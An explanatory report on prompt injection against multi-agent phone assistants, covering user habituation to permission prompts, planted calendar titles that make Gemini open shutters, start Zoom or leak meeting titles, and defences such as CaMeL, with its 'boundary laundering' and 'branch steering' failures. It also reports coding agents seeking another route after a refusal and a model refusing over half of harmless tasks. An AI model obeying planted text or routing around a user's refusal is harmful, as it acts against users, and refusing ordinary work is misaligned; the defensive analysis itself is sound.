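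In both groups, 17 percent paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In the laboratory, 42 percent didn't know that permissions existed. Only 3 percent of the online group correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. The questions were not easy, and the researchers later discovered that their intended answer to the one about the camera was wrong. But 20 percent of the laboratory group could describe a specific time they had cancelled an installation because of the permissions.

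These figures are about a screen that Android has since replaced. It listed an app's general permissions, which are harder to judge than a request to take one action. The figures give reason to doubt that people read everything a phone shows them, but they don't show how many people would approve a request to open their windows.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code, approve 97 percent of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, during each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it.

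About 17 percent of the testers refused early in a session and about 5 percent refused after 50 or more requests, as you would expect if they were habituated. But more than four in five approved the dangerous command even early on, so repetition can't be the main explanation. The testers worked in a test environment with no projects of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic was also arguing for an automatic check that would replace most of these requests, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly.

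The same users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Some may want a different plan, but the figure still suggests that people give more thought to deciding on a whole task once than to deciding on each step.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half, and their comments became fewer and shorter. Their approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so they had not become more lenient in general. But the agents may have improved, in which case approving more of their work would be reasonable.

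In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of those, users had let actions go through automatically, and in 31 the request showed a command without explaining its effect on the user's files. A report can involve both problems, and the second can lead to the first, because people who can't understand the requests have little reason to keep reviewing them.

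#### People outside the software industry

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry, a group closer to the people who use phone assistants. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

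One group of participants had to approve or refuse every action. They approved 96 of the 238 requests that went too far, or 40.3 percent. In this group, 88 percent let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 35 percent let it read private messages and 21 percent let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. The other two groups saw fewer requests, because a model or the participants' own rules settled some of them, but they approved a larger share of the excessive requests they did see (46.1 and 66.8 percent).

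Fewer requests did not make people more careful, which suggests that habituation is not the whole problem. However, eighteen actions may be too few for habituation to set in, and the group that set its own rules was asked only about the kinds of action it had chosen. The results still suggest that people judge a request partly by whether it seems helpful, as a call to the airport does. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so a user's feeling of control is poor evidence that confirmation is working.

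Yan's simulation contained no planted text, and users might have welcomed some of the excessive actions. A request to open the windows during a conversation about meetings would stand out more than those actions. An attacker would be more likely to get approval for an action that fitted the conversation, such as opening a link to one of the meetings.

Refusing a request may not stop the attack either. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, coding agents are built to look for another way to finish a task after the user refuses permission. A phone assistant that did the same could make a different request, because the planted text would still be in its context. It would be safer to treat the refusal of an unexpected action as a warning and end the session.

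### Countdown, notice and undo

Nassi and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, three measures that interrupt the user less. The assistant could show a countdown with a cancel button before it acts, tell the user afterwards what it did, or offer a way to undo the action.

The researchers leave the countdown out of their second risk assessment because it makes the user responsible for stopping the attack. That is an odd reason, since several of the defences they do include rely on user confirmation. A better reason is that the action goes ahead if the user doesn't respond to a countdown, but not if the user doesn't respond to a confirmation request. Only the confirmation request would protect someone who has put the phone down after speaking to the assistant. The researchers recommend the countdown only for attacks that have got past every other defence, and that use is reasonable because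 these attacks begin while the user is talking to the assistant.

Notifying the user after an action can't prevent it, but it can shorten the harm. Nassi and colleagues point out that a user who is away might not discover for hours or days that the boiler is on. A message saying that Gemini had turned it on would also let the user know that the boiler wasn't faulty. The message should come from a record of the tool call, because a misled model might misdescribe or omit the action. Google already notifies users when its defences stop an injection, but users need notice most when an injection succeeds.

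An undo option lets the user reverse an action, which is often simple for household equipment. The researchers give the example of a button that closes the windows again. For the other attacks, how much undoing can repair varies widely.

| What the attack did | What undo can restore | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the shutters | The shutters close | Anything a person outside saw or photographed, or a burglary in the meantime |
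| Turned on the boiler | The boiler goes off | The cost of the energy |
| Deleted an event | The event returns, if the assistant kept a copy | A meeting the user has already missed |
| Started a download | The file goes | Probably nothing, if nobody opened it |
| Streamed video through Zoom | The call ends | Whatever the attacker saw or recorded |
| Sent out meeting titles or an email subject | Nothing | The attacker's copy of the text |
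| Revealed the phone's rough location | Nothing | The attacker's knowledge of where the user was |

Undoing an action can return a device or a calendar to its earlier state, but it can't make another person forget what they learned. For example, the researchers rate the Zoom attack's operational impact as minor, because the user can easily end the call, but its privacy impact as critical.

This suggests a way to reduce the number of requests. An assistant could switch a light without asking, report that it had done so and offer to switch it back. It could ask for confirmation only before actions that nobody can reverse, such as starting a video call or sending a message. *Let the Agent Do It?* makes a related proposal, that permission requests should show whether the user could recover from the action.

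Sorting actions this way is difficult because the same tool can do both kinds. Opening a web page is routine on a phone, and the user can close the page at once. But if the address contains the titles of six meetings, the harm is permanent as soon as the browser sends it. Asking about every address would teach people to approve them all, so something other than the user has to detect private text in an address.

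## Which defences do not depend on the user?

An automatic defence has to stop attacks without blocking the ordinary requests that resemble them. Suppose a user tells the assistant, "Read my next meeting and join its video call." The calendar agent finds the meeting, the Utilities agent opens its link, and Zoom starts. Now suppose the user asks only what meetings are coming up, but the title of a stranger's event contains an instruction to join that event's call. After the user's next reply, the Utilities agent opens the event's link and Zoom starts.

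The same agents act in the same order on the same kind of link. The only difference is whether the user or a planted title prompted the call. A good defence would allow the user's request and block the planted title.

### The study's proposals

When Nassi and colleagues scored the risk a second time, they assumed five defences: context isolation, limits on chained calls, input and output checks, a rule about outside data, and a comparison of two runs. They also advise people to switch off agents they don't need. Switching off the Utilities agent would work, since neither request can reach Zoom without it, but they left this measure out of the scoring because it relies on the user and removes a function instead of making it safe.

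#### Isolation and limits on chained calls

Gemini already used context isolation and allowed only the orchestrator to start an agent when the attacks worked. Both meeting requests comply with these restrictions.

The researchers would further limit chaining, in which one call leads to the next. If an agent used several of its tools in a single "inference", the assistant would need the user's approval for each one after the first. To counter the agent and app attacks, they would allow only one agent call per inference.

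If an inference means one turn of the conversation, as the paper seems to intend, the limit of one call interrupts the user's request but not the attack. The user's request needs two agents in the same turn, so the assistant would have to stop after reading out the meeting and wait for another message. The planted title takes effect only after another message, so the calendar agent runs in one turn and the Utilities agent in the next, which keeps the attack within the limit.

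The same problem affects tool misuse, where the researchers rely only on chaining limits. In their demonstration, the calendar event disappeared only after the user replied.

#### Input and output checks

The researchers recommend checking each agent's input and output with fixed rules rather than a trained classifier, because rules are often simpler to build and less vulnerable to text designed to fool a model. They suggest searching the output for offensive words and for a special symbol used to call an agent by name.

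Judging by the researchers' own titles, calling an agent doesn't seem to require that symbol, although the paper describes it as necessary. The check would have caught the invitations for the windows and the boiler, but not the ones that opened Zoom and started the download, because they don't contain the symbol. The user's request would usually pass the check, but it would occasionally raise a false alarm because the symbol also appears in ordinary event titles.

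A broader check could look for phrases that are common in prompt injections. Google (2026) searched web pages for such phrases and found them mostly in harmless text, and a security team's calendar might cause similar false alarms. Missed attacks are more worrying here, because many real invitations ask people to join by video, and a planted title could use similar wording.

#### A rule about outside data

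Under the strictest of the proposed rules, the assistant may not start another agent after a tool has brought in outside data. This would block the planted title, provided the rule stayed in force for the rest of the conversation. (Delayed invocation arose because Gemini's earlier restriction lapsed after one turn.)

It would also block the user's request, since the assistant has to read the calendar to find the link. A user who had just asked about the day's meetings would have to start a new conversation before the assistant could turn on the lights.

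Such a rule inconveniences users less when it covers an action that rarely depends on other people's text. For example, the researchers would stop the assistant from updating its long-term memory after it had read outside data, and few users would miss those updates.

#### Comparing two runs

The researchers' comparison of runs with and without the outside data needn't involve the user. In the second risk assessment, they assume that the assistant refuses to make a call if the two runs differ.

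This blocks the planted title, because without the calendar entries the assistant has no instruction to open Zoom. But it also has no link for the user's request, so the two runs differ again and it refuses that request too.

A designer might do better to replace the real event with a made-up one. The user's request would then open Zoom in both runs, with only the address changed, while the planted title would open it only in the run with the real event. The assistant would still have to do the work twice, and the comparison would have to allow for some differences, since a language model can respond differently to the same input. The researchers didn't test any version of this defence.

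| Defence | Planted title | User's request |
|---|---|---|
| Context isolation | Gets through | Works |
| Only the orchestrator may start an agent | Gets through | Works |
| One agent call per turn | Gets through on the next turn | Halts until the user sends another message |
| Check for the special symbol | Gets through without the symbol | Works, apart from false alarms |
| No agent calls after outside data | Fails, if the rule lasts all conversation | Fails |
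| Comparison with a run without the data | Fails | Fails, unless a made-up event replaces the real one |

The last two defences do not meet the user's needs because they treat any influence from outside data as suspect. The user wants the link to come from the calendar, but does not want the calendar's contents to determine whether Zoom opens.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), makes that distinction by having the assistant plan its actions before it reads any outside data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works and tests it on systems with several agents.

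The design builds on Simon Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, which divides the work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and decides what to do, but never sees outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text but can't use the assistant's tools.

In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a Python program. For the user's meeting request, the program would have three steps:

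1. Get the next event from the calendar.
2. Have the quarantined model find the video link in the event.
3. Open that link.

The privileged model writes all three steps before the calendar returns anything, so the program uses a placeholder for the link, like x in algebra. An interpreter then runs the program and fills in the real values. The privileged model doesn't read the event title, whatever it contains.

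If the user asks only what meetings are coming up, the program gets the events and displays them. The planted title appears in the answer as text, and Zoom stays closed because the program doesn't include it. CaMeL therefore allows the user's request and blocks the instruction in the planted title, while none of the study's proposals, as described, does both.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, using the term more exactly than Nassi and colleagues do. A system has it if its actions stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. If the plan contains alternatives, outside data may determine which one the system follows but can't add a new one.

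Delayed invocation complicates this because the privileged model has to make a new plan when the user replies. If its input includes the assistant's previous answer, it also includes the planted title. A phone assistant built on CaMeL would therefore have to keep outside text from the privileged model in later turns too, and use placeholders for follow-up requests such as "join the second one".

#### Whose link is it?

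An assistant with a fixed plan can still join the wrong meeting. Suppose the user says, "Read my next meeting and join its video call," and the stranger's event is next in the calendar. The assistant follows the user's plan exactly and opens the stranger's link, because the plan uses whatever link the event contains.

For such cases, CaMeL also tags each value with its source, and its interpreter checks a security policy before each call. A policy could, for instance, stop the assistant from sending private data to anyone without permission to read it. This could stop the leak of meeting titles through a web address, because the address would carry a tag showing that it contained calendar data, and nobody would have to spot the titles at the end of it.

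A policy for the video link is harder to write. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such systems, gives a comparable example in which an assistant sends an email to an address found in another email. The address remains untrusted because its tag stays with it. The policy requires only the subject and body to be trusted, so the assistant may send the message. The mathematics then guarantees that changing the untrusted email can't change the subject or body, but not that the message goes to the right person.

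The video link poses the same problem as that address. A policy that accepts only trusted links would prevent the user from ever joining a call from the calendar, while one that accepts any link would let the stranger's link through. As a compromise, the assistant could open links only from known contacts or from events the user has accepted. That would stop most strangers but not a hostile spouse or colleague, and it would inconvenience people who meet new clients.

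CaMeL restricts the Python its plans can use, but *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that some remaining features, such as the way errors redirect a program, make it difficult to work out in advance where information can flow. The paper recommends a purpose-built language with simple conditions and limits on loops.

### When one protected agent instructs another

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, whereas Gemini has an orchestrator that instructs several. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent separately isn't enough.

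In one demonstration, an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent each ran CaMeL. The user asked the system to summarise some job applications and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The database contained a planted instruction to send the same information to an outside email address.

The database agent and the orchestrator both followed their plans. The orchestrator put the summary into its written instruction to the notification agent, which treated the whole instruction as coming from its user. The notification agent's planner read the planted text and added a step to email the outside address.

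The researchers call this "boundary laundering", because text that one agent treats as untrusted reaches the next agent as a trusted instruction. The same thing could happen with the user's meeting request if the orchestrator copied the whole event into its instruction to the Utilities agent. Text in the event title could then reach that agent as an instruction to open something else.

Protecting each agent separately works better when the same agent reads the planted text and carries out the harmful action, as in tool misuse. The researchers tried an existing attack in which text in a public database leads an agent to open a private one. With CaMeL in each agent, all five attempts failed. Five attempts is a small sample, but the result is what one would expect from the design.

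#### Why the problem is general

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that the failure isn't peculiar to their example. They describe a system as

M = (A, H, T),

where A is the set of agents, H is the hierarchy that determines which agent may call which, and T is the set of tools. They assume that a user can ask for the result of any tool, and can ask an agent to use one tool or lower agent and then pass the result to another. If the system has at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, it lacks control-flow integrity, even if each agent has it.

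The proof concerns the agent that reads the untrusted data. If there is an agent below it, some user request will lead it to include the data in an instruction to that agent. If there is an agent above it, some request will lead the higher agent to receive the data and send it back down in a new instruction. In both cases, an agent makes a plan based on untrusted data. The proof shows only that some request can go wrong.

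The proposed defence, multi-CaMeL, separates instructions from data whenever one agent calls another. The receiving agent's planner reads the instruction, while the data arrives as values that the planner can refer to but not read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data keeps its tags. In the meeting example, the orchestrator would tell the Utilities agent to open the supplied link and would send the link separately.

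### Test results and costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the protection with an adapted version of AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. They divided each set of tools among several agents under an orchestrator. For each model and level of protection, they ran 949 tasks containing planted instructions. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
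|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

All the attacks that got past CaMeL in separate agents involved boundary laundering. Two older models account for most of the improvement in the averages. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the researchers caution that stronger attacks might have succeeded. They cite a large test in which attackers who adapted their methods beat every frontier model.

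These tests used CaMeL without any security policies. They support the claim that outside text can't rewrite the plan, but they don't show how well a policy would handle a stranger's link in a meeting the user asked to join.

With this protection, agents complete considerably fewer tasks. The researchers gave the same five models 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-step professional work, with no attack. Running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drops were 13.4 points and a further 0.85, which together mean about one more failed task in every seven.

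This is difficult partly because the planner has to write a program for data it hasn't seen. The researchers had to describe the format of every tool's output, which they regard as a modest, one-time job. The approach suits a request to join the next meeting, because the steps are known in advance, but not "Deal with whatever Anna asks for in her email", because the user wants the email to determine the steps.

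A model's caution can also make it less useful. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in the adapted AgentDojo when there was no planted text. The researchers suspect it associated the test environment with attacks, so it might refuse less in ordinary use.

Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL was also much more secure than several simpler defences in its original evaluation, with comparatively modest drawbacks. Ilia Shumailov co-wrote both papers, so the newer study isn't fully independent. Both evaluations used benchmarks rather than a phone assistant with real accounts.

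#### Operating a screen

An assistant that taps through an app is harder to protect, because it normally decides each step after seeing the result of the last. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the approach to agents that operate a computer's screen. The agent writes one plan at the start, with alternatives for what might appear. With this defence, larger commercial models kept at most 57 percent of their performance when allowed five attempts at each task.

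Those alternatives give an attacker another way to influence the agent. A plan for the video call might tell the agent to tap "Join" if that button appears and to sign in if it doesn't. Someone who controls what the screen displays could cause the quarantined model to report the wrong thing, and so choose which step the agent takes. The paper calls this "branch steering". The attacker is limited to steps already in the plan, but the paper reports that some of these attacks still worked after further defences were added.

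### Google's automatic defences

Google describes several overlapping layers of defence for Gemini, on the assumption that any one of them may miss an attack. It hasn't said that Gemini uses CaMeL on phones.

Before outside material reaches Gemini's planner, classifiers scan search results, web pages, emails and files for planted instructions. The model also runs its own checks, meant to help it treat this material as information rather than as instructions. These measures do not affect the user's meeting request unless they raise a false alarm. They might catch a planted title full of commands but miss one that reads like a normal invitation. Google acknowledges that no detector catches every attempt.

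Fixed rules outside the model restrict which addresses Gemini may open or send information to. They should work well against the leak of meeting titles, because they can block an unfamiliar server however persuasive the planted text was. They are less useful against the video call. A stranger's Zoom meeting is on the same service as a colleague's, so a rule that checks only the service will allow both or block both.

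The Action Safety Agent is the layer most directly relevant to the hand-off. It is the automatic check that can ask for confirmation even after the user has chosen "Always allow". Before Gemini changes something on a website or through a connected tool, this agent compares the user's original request, the steps taken so far and the details of the proposed action. It could therefore distinguish the user who asked to join a call from the one who only asked about meetings. Unlike CaMeL, it doesn't require a complete plan in advance, so Gemini can adapt as it works.

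The disadvantage is that the check has to be right each time. If the steps so far include the event's text, the planted title could also influence the check. Google doesn't say how much outside text the Action Safety Agent receives.

Chrome's auto browse feature, which carries out tasks on websites, uses a model called the User Alignment Critic to review the agent's proposed actions. Google Cloud says the critic was partly inspired by CaMeL and receives only metadata about each action. According to Google, it is isolated from untrusted content. This makes it harder for planted text to mislead the critic, but if the metadata shows only that the proposed action is to open a Zoom link, the critic can't check whose meeting it is. Chrome also limits the agent to websites relevant to the task.

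These descriptions are Google's own. Google says that before launch its security teams planted instructions in documents, emails and web pages and turned what they found into automated tests, but it gives no success rates. SafeBreach's later attacks on Gemini, which got past the 2025 fixes, are independent evidence about a live product, but they don't test the newer design.

### Which layers protect actions on the phone?

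Some of these layers apply only to work in Google's data centres. Gemini normally browses websites and runs code in an isolated virtual machine in the cloud. Another layer, Policy Guardian, inspects Gemini's commands, scripts and file changes there. Neither layer would apply to a link that the Utilities agent opens on a phone.

It is less clear whether the other layers apply on the phone. Google says the Action Safety Agent covers "external web and app tools", which could include phone apps or only online services connected to Gemini. The link rules cover addresses that Gemini opens, but Google doesn't say whether they also cover links passed to another app on the phone. Google did report improved link handling after Nassi and colleagues' attacks, so some link protection probably reached the phone.

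Google's *Android's Agentic Future*, a post from 12 May 2026, describes protections on the phone itself, according to Webster (2026) in *Google Details Security and Privacy Framework for Gemini Intelligence on Android*. The post says that Gemini can reach only the apps the user allows, and not the rest of the device. It also says that Google was still building safeguards against prompt injection into Android for Gemini's actions, similar to those in Chrome's auto browse. Privacy Guides complained in *Android Introduces New Privacy and Security Protections* (2026) that the announcements did not make clear how people could protect themselves from prompt injection.

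Limiting Gemini to apps the user has allowed would stop the planted title from opening Zoom if the user had never allowed Zoom. But someone who regularly asks Gemini to join calls will have allowed it, and the attacker could then use the same permission.

#### The container and the "cage"

Sameer Samat, who runs Android at Google, has described a stricter arrangement in which Gemini, when it starts a task in an app, works in a virtual window with the app the user has designated and can't leave that window to use other apps, according to Android Authority's *Google shares more details about Android Halo and how it'll work*. This is also Google's own description and is not backed by outside testing.

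If it works as Samat says, planted text in a shopping app couldn't lead Gemini to open Zoom from inside the window. But in the 2025 study's attack, the Utilities agent gave Android a link without operating an app's screen, which Samat's description doesn't cover. A container also doesn't distinguish between meetings, so if the user has designated Zoom, the stranger's meeting is as accessible as any other. Similarly, *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that if a sandbox permits email, planted text can still cause private data to be sent out in a plausible message.

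In September, t3n (2026) reported that Google had built a kind of security cage for AI agents deep inside Android. TecnoAndroid's *Android ha già una gabbia per gli agenti AI, ma è vuota* uses "cage" to mean the permission an assistant needs before it can call other apps' functions through AppFunctions, and does not describe a container around a running agent. It calls the cage empty because Gemini's access was still limited to a small group of testers.

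Because that permission checks only which assistant is calling, it can't distinguish the stranger's request from the user's.

The table shows what Google says about where each layer applies.

| Layer | Tasks in the cloud | Actions on the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated virtual machines | Yes, for web browsing and code | No |
| Policy Guardian | Yes, for commands, scripts and file changes | No |
| Classifiers and model-level checks | Yes | Probably for emails and files; Google doesn't mention text on an app's screen |
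| Fixed link rules | Yes | Unclear for links passed to another app |
| Action Safety Agent | Yes, for websites and connected tools | Unclear for phone apps |
| Limit to allowed apps | Not relevant | Yes |
| Virtual window | Not relevant | Yes, for tasks inside the window |
| AppFunctions permission | Not relevant | Yes, but it checks only which assistant is calling |
| New Android safeguards against injection | Not relevant | In development in May 2026 |

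## Do the findings hold for other assistants and phones?

The direct evidence concerns one company's assistants at one time. Nassi and colleagues attacked Gemini in early 2025, when Google's 2.0 Flash or 1.5 Pro model could serve as the orchestrator, and they got it to open other apps only on Android. But they draw conclusions about language-model systems "in production" generally, and look ahead to the use of such models in driverless cars and humanoid robots. Applying the findings to another assistant requires either a successful attack on it or good reason to think it has the features the attacks relied on.

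The limit to Android probably reflects what Google let Gemini do on each phone, since iPhone apps can open links too. It doesn't show that Gemini resists planted text better on the iPhone.

### What a hand-off requires

The attack on the shutters needed four things:

1. An outsider's text reached the model's context.
2. The model chose its next call with that text in view.
3. The model could call another agent or app.
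4. Nothing independent of the model stopped the call.

None of these four conditions is specific to Google or to phones. The programming frameworks that Triedman and colleagues attacked met all four, even when the agents ran in a fixed order, because each agent still chose what to do on its turn.

Products that lack one of the four are safe from hand-offs, but not necessarily from other attacks. A program that summarises email but can't act may mislead its user about what an email says, but it can't open a window. Google Voice Search in 2014 could act, but it had no model that read the calendar and then decided what to do next, so a planted event title would have had no effect on it.

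A hand-off is possible when all four conditions are met, but the model also has to follow the planted text. Peters-Gill and colleagues found in their benchmark that models differ a great deal in this. Two assistants with the same design but different models could therefore behave quite differently, so a success rate measured on one can't be assumed for the other. A low attack success rate also doesn't guarantee that an assistant will stay safe, because attackers can change their wording.

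An assistant's design can thus tell us whether it is exposed, but only a test can tell us how badly.

### Apple's assistant

On the iPhone, apps offer functions to the system through App Intents, Apple's counterpart to AppFunctions. A developer defines each action, such as creating a note, in the app's code, along with the details it needs. The system can then offer the action to Siri and Shortcuts, an app for combining actions. The developer can require that the phone be unlocked. An action can also ask the user for confirmation before it does anything, though not every action has to.

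App Intents give Siri access to other apps, and an assistant that reads messages or email will have other people's text in its context. The risk depends mostly on how freely the model can choose actions after reading that text. A planted message can't add an action if the user's request alone determines which action runs. But if the model can choose a further action after reading the message, Siri is in much the same position as Gemini, and the user's protection depends on whether that action asks for confirmation.

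No published test seems to have shown text planted in one iPhone app leading Siri to act in another. That doesn't show that Siri is resistant to such attacks, because nobody had shown that a calendar entry could move shutters through Gemini until three researchers tried it.

Apple (2026) listed indirect prompt injection and "cascading failures across interconnected applications and AI agents" among the risks in its response to the European Commission's spring 2026 consultation on opening Android to rival assistants. It argued that only the operating system can impose controls across a whole phone. For example, the system can limit the content that reaches each app, capture the screen in a process that no app can enter, and leave sensitive parts of the screen out of the capture.

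These controls would reduce what an assistant can read and therefore leak. They would be less effective against an assistant with legitimate access to both the mail and messaging apps, because both the program and its call would be permitted. Apple was also arguing a case about Android, not reporting tests of Siri.

### Phone makers' assistants and agents that read screens

There is some direct evidence about assistants from companies other than Google and Apple. *From Assistants to Adversaries* (2025) examined three kinds of phone agent: those that manufacturers build into their phones, such as Honor's YOYO Assistant; third-party agents that work across apps, such as Zhipu AI's AutoGLM; and frameworks for building such agents, such as Alibaba's Mobile Agent. The researchers identified 11 points at which an attacker could interfere, from how an agent interprets language to how it operates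 screens and runs system functions. They then built a semi-automated tool, AgentScan, to test agents at all 11 points, and found that the worst agents were vulnerable at eight of them.

This is good evidence that weaknesses in phone agents extend well beyond Gemini, but weaker evidence about hand-offs. The figure of eight out of 11 counts the kinds of attack that worked on an agent, not how often they worked. An agent could also fail several of the tests without text in one app ever leading to an action in another.

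*GhostEI-Bench* (2025) showed deceptive overlays and false notifications to agents working on emulated Android phones, and found that current models were often deceived. To draw an overlay on top of other apps, an attacker normally needs an app on the victim's phone, as in the older Android attacks. The attacker may only need to send a message to make a notification appear, which is how SafeBreach reached Gemini after the 2025 fixes.

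Results from screen-reading agents need to be sorted by outcome before they can be compared with the attacks on Gemini. Suppose a false notification appears while an agent is ordering coffee for a user. The agent might dismiss it and carry on, tap it and never return to the order (a distraction), or stop with an error (a failure). It might also leave the coffee app, open a messaging app and send something to the attacker, and only this outcome is a hand-off. A benchmark will overstate the risk of hand-offs if it counts every departure from the task as a successful attack, and it can't detect them if it records only whether the coffee arrived.

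A screen-reading agent also makes the distinction between agent invocation and app invocation less clear. The same model may read the screen, choose the next step and do the tapping. If planted text gets such an agent to switch to another app, app invocation occurs without agent invocation, because no second agent takes over.

| Source | What the researchers attacked | Did another agent or app act? |
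|---|---|---|
| Nassi and colleagues | Gemini in early 2025 | Yes, both, in recorded demonstrations |
| SafeBreach | Gemini after the 2025 fixes | Yes, including links and Zoom |
| Triedman and colleagues | AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, none of them on a phone | Yes, another agent, in repeated trials |
| *From Assistants to Adversaries* | Phone makers' agents, third-party agents and frameworks | The count of weaknesses doesn't separate this from other attacks |
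| *GhostEI-Bench* | Screen-reading agents on emulated phones | A deceived agent need not have moved to another app |

The demonstrations on real phones show hand-offs but include no success rates, and the best evidence on success rates comes from software that doesn't run on a phone. It is still unknown how often a message planted in one app makes Gemini, YOYO or AutoGLM do something unrequested in another.

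### Rival assistants on Android

Many rival assistants currently lack access to other apps. Google reserves most of the newer ways to connect apps for Gemini, but European law will soon require it to share them.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) places obligations on "gatekeepers", large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper must give others free and effective access to the features its operating system controls. The European Commission opened proceedings in January 2026 to specify what this means for AI services on Android, published draft measures in April and adopted a final decision on 16 July. The decision is legally binding, but it makes no finding that Google broke the law and imposes no fine (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026).

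#### What Google must open

The decision covers 11 features, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026), though Wolters Kluwer's legal commentary *Keeping the Gate* (2026) lists 12. Four of the 11 concern the home button, wake words and AI models that run on the phone. The other seven affect what an assistant can read and do.

| Feature | What a rival assistant will be able to do | Can Google require certification? |
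|---|---|---|
| Centralised access to app data | Search data on the phone that the apps and the user have chosen to share | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Use the screen's contents and sensor data to suggest actions unprompted | Yes |
| Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Structured on-device integration | Call functions that apps offer, for instance through AppFunctions | Yes |
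| Screen automation | Operate other apps in a separate virtual window | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings such as Bluetooth and control media | Yes |
| Background execution | Work while the user isn't looking at the assistant | No |

Google must provide all this free of charge, on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own. It must do so in the next major release, Android 18, and no later than 1 August 2027, except that it has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time. Access for rivals must work as well as access for Gemini, without needlessly awkward settings, and Google can't require the user to make a rival the default assistant.

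The function-calling provision alone covers much of what a hand-off requires. It requires Google to make Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone available through function calling. An assistant with access to these apps could read a stranger's email in one and then send a message or place a call in another.

However, rival assistants can be exposed to the simplest of the 2025 attacks even without the decision, because any Android app on the screen can open a link without special permission. A third-party assistant that reads email and lets its model open links may already meet all four conditions.

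The features for context and background work could also make an attack easier to start. In the attacks on Gemini, the user had to ask about meetings or email before the planted text took effect. In one of the Commission's examples of a proactive suggestion, an assistant shows the user's flight number when their partner asks for it in a message. The assistant has to read that message before the user asks it anything, and an attacker's message could enter the context in the same way. If the assistant can also act in the background, the user may not be there to see Zoom open. Google's own services already make such suggestions through a feature called Magic Cue, so the concern applies to Google as well as its rivals.

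#### The security conditions

Google may require an assistant to meet privacy, security and integrity standards for the five features marked "Yes" in the table. Google and independent third parties will certify assistants. Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when it must also start accepting applications. Each assistant's assessment may take no more than four weeks.

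Wolters Kluwer quotes some of the permitted criteria. An assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", and its developer must keep up with new AI vulnerabilities and have a process for testing the assistant's resilience. Prompt injection is presumably one of the key agentic risks. Google may also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if Google has a "consistent body of evidence" of practices that can cause users immediate harm.

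These conditions have to deal with two dangers: a dishonest developer who wants the user's data, and an honest developer's assistant that follows instructions in a stranger's email. Certification, suspension and the user's choice of which assistant to install all help against the first, but only the hardening requirement helps much against the second. It's unclear whether Google could suspend an assistant because its developer was slow to fix an injection flaw, since the test refers to harmful "practices".

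Wolters Kluwer objects that criteria such as "adequately hardened" give the Commission nothing it can measure, unlike a list of permissions or a documented interface. The research on prompt injection supports this objection, since an assistant could pass a fixed set of test injections and still fail against a new one. Four weeks is probably enough to run known attacks, but it leaves little time to devise others. An assessor could instead check the design, for example whether outside text can ever add a step to the assistant's plan. Such a property would be easier to verify and harder for an attacker to get around, but the tests of CaMeL showed that assistants built this way complete fewer tasks.

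#### The Commission's reasoning and Google's objection

The European Commission's argument starts with competition. About 60 percent of mobile users in Europe have an Android phone, and assistants are becoming one of the main ways people use their phones. Gemini can act in other apps and draw on the user's context, while assistants that users install themselves mostly can't. The Commission concludes that rivals need access as deep as Gemini's to compete. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, supported the draft measures on similar grounds and called them well targeted.

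The Commission holds that the law already gives Google what it needs to protect security. Article 6(7) lets a gatekeeper take measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate to protect the integrity of its system. European data protection and cybersecurity rules still apply. Users decide which assistants can access which features, and they may prefer one with better security than Gemini.

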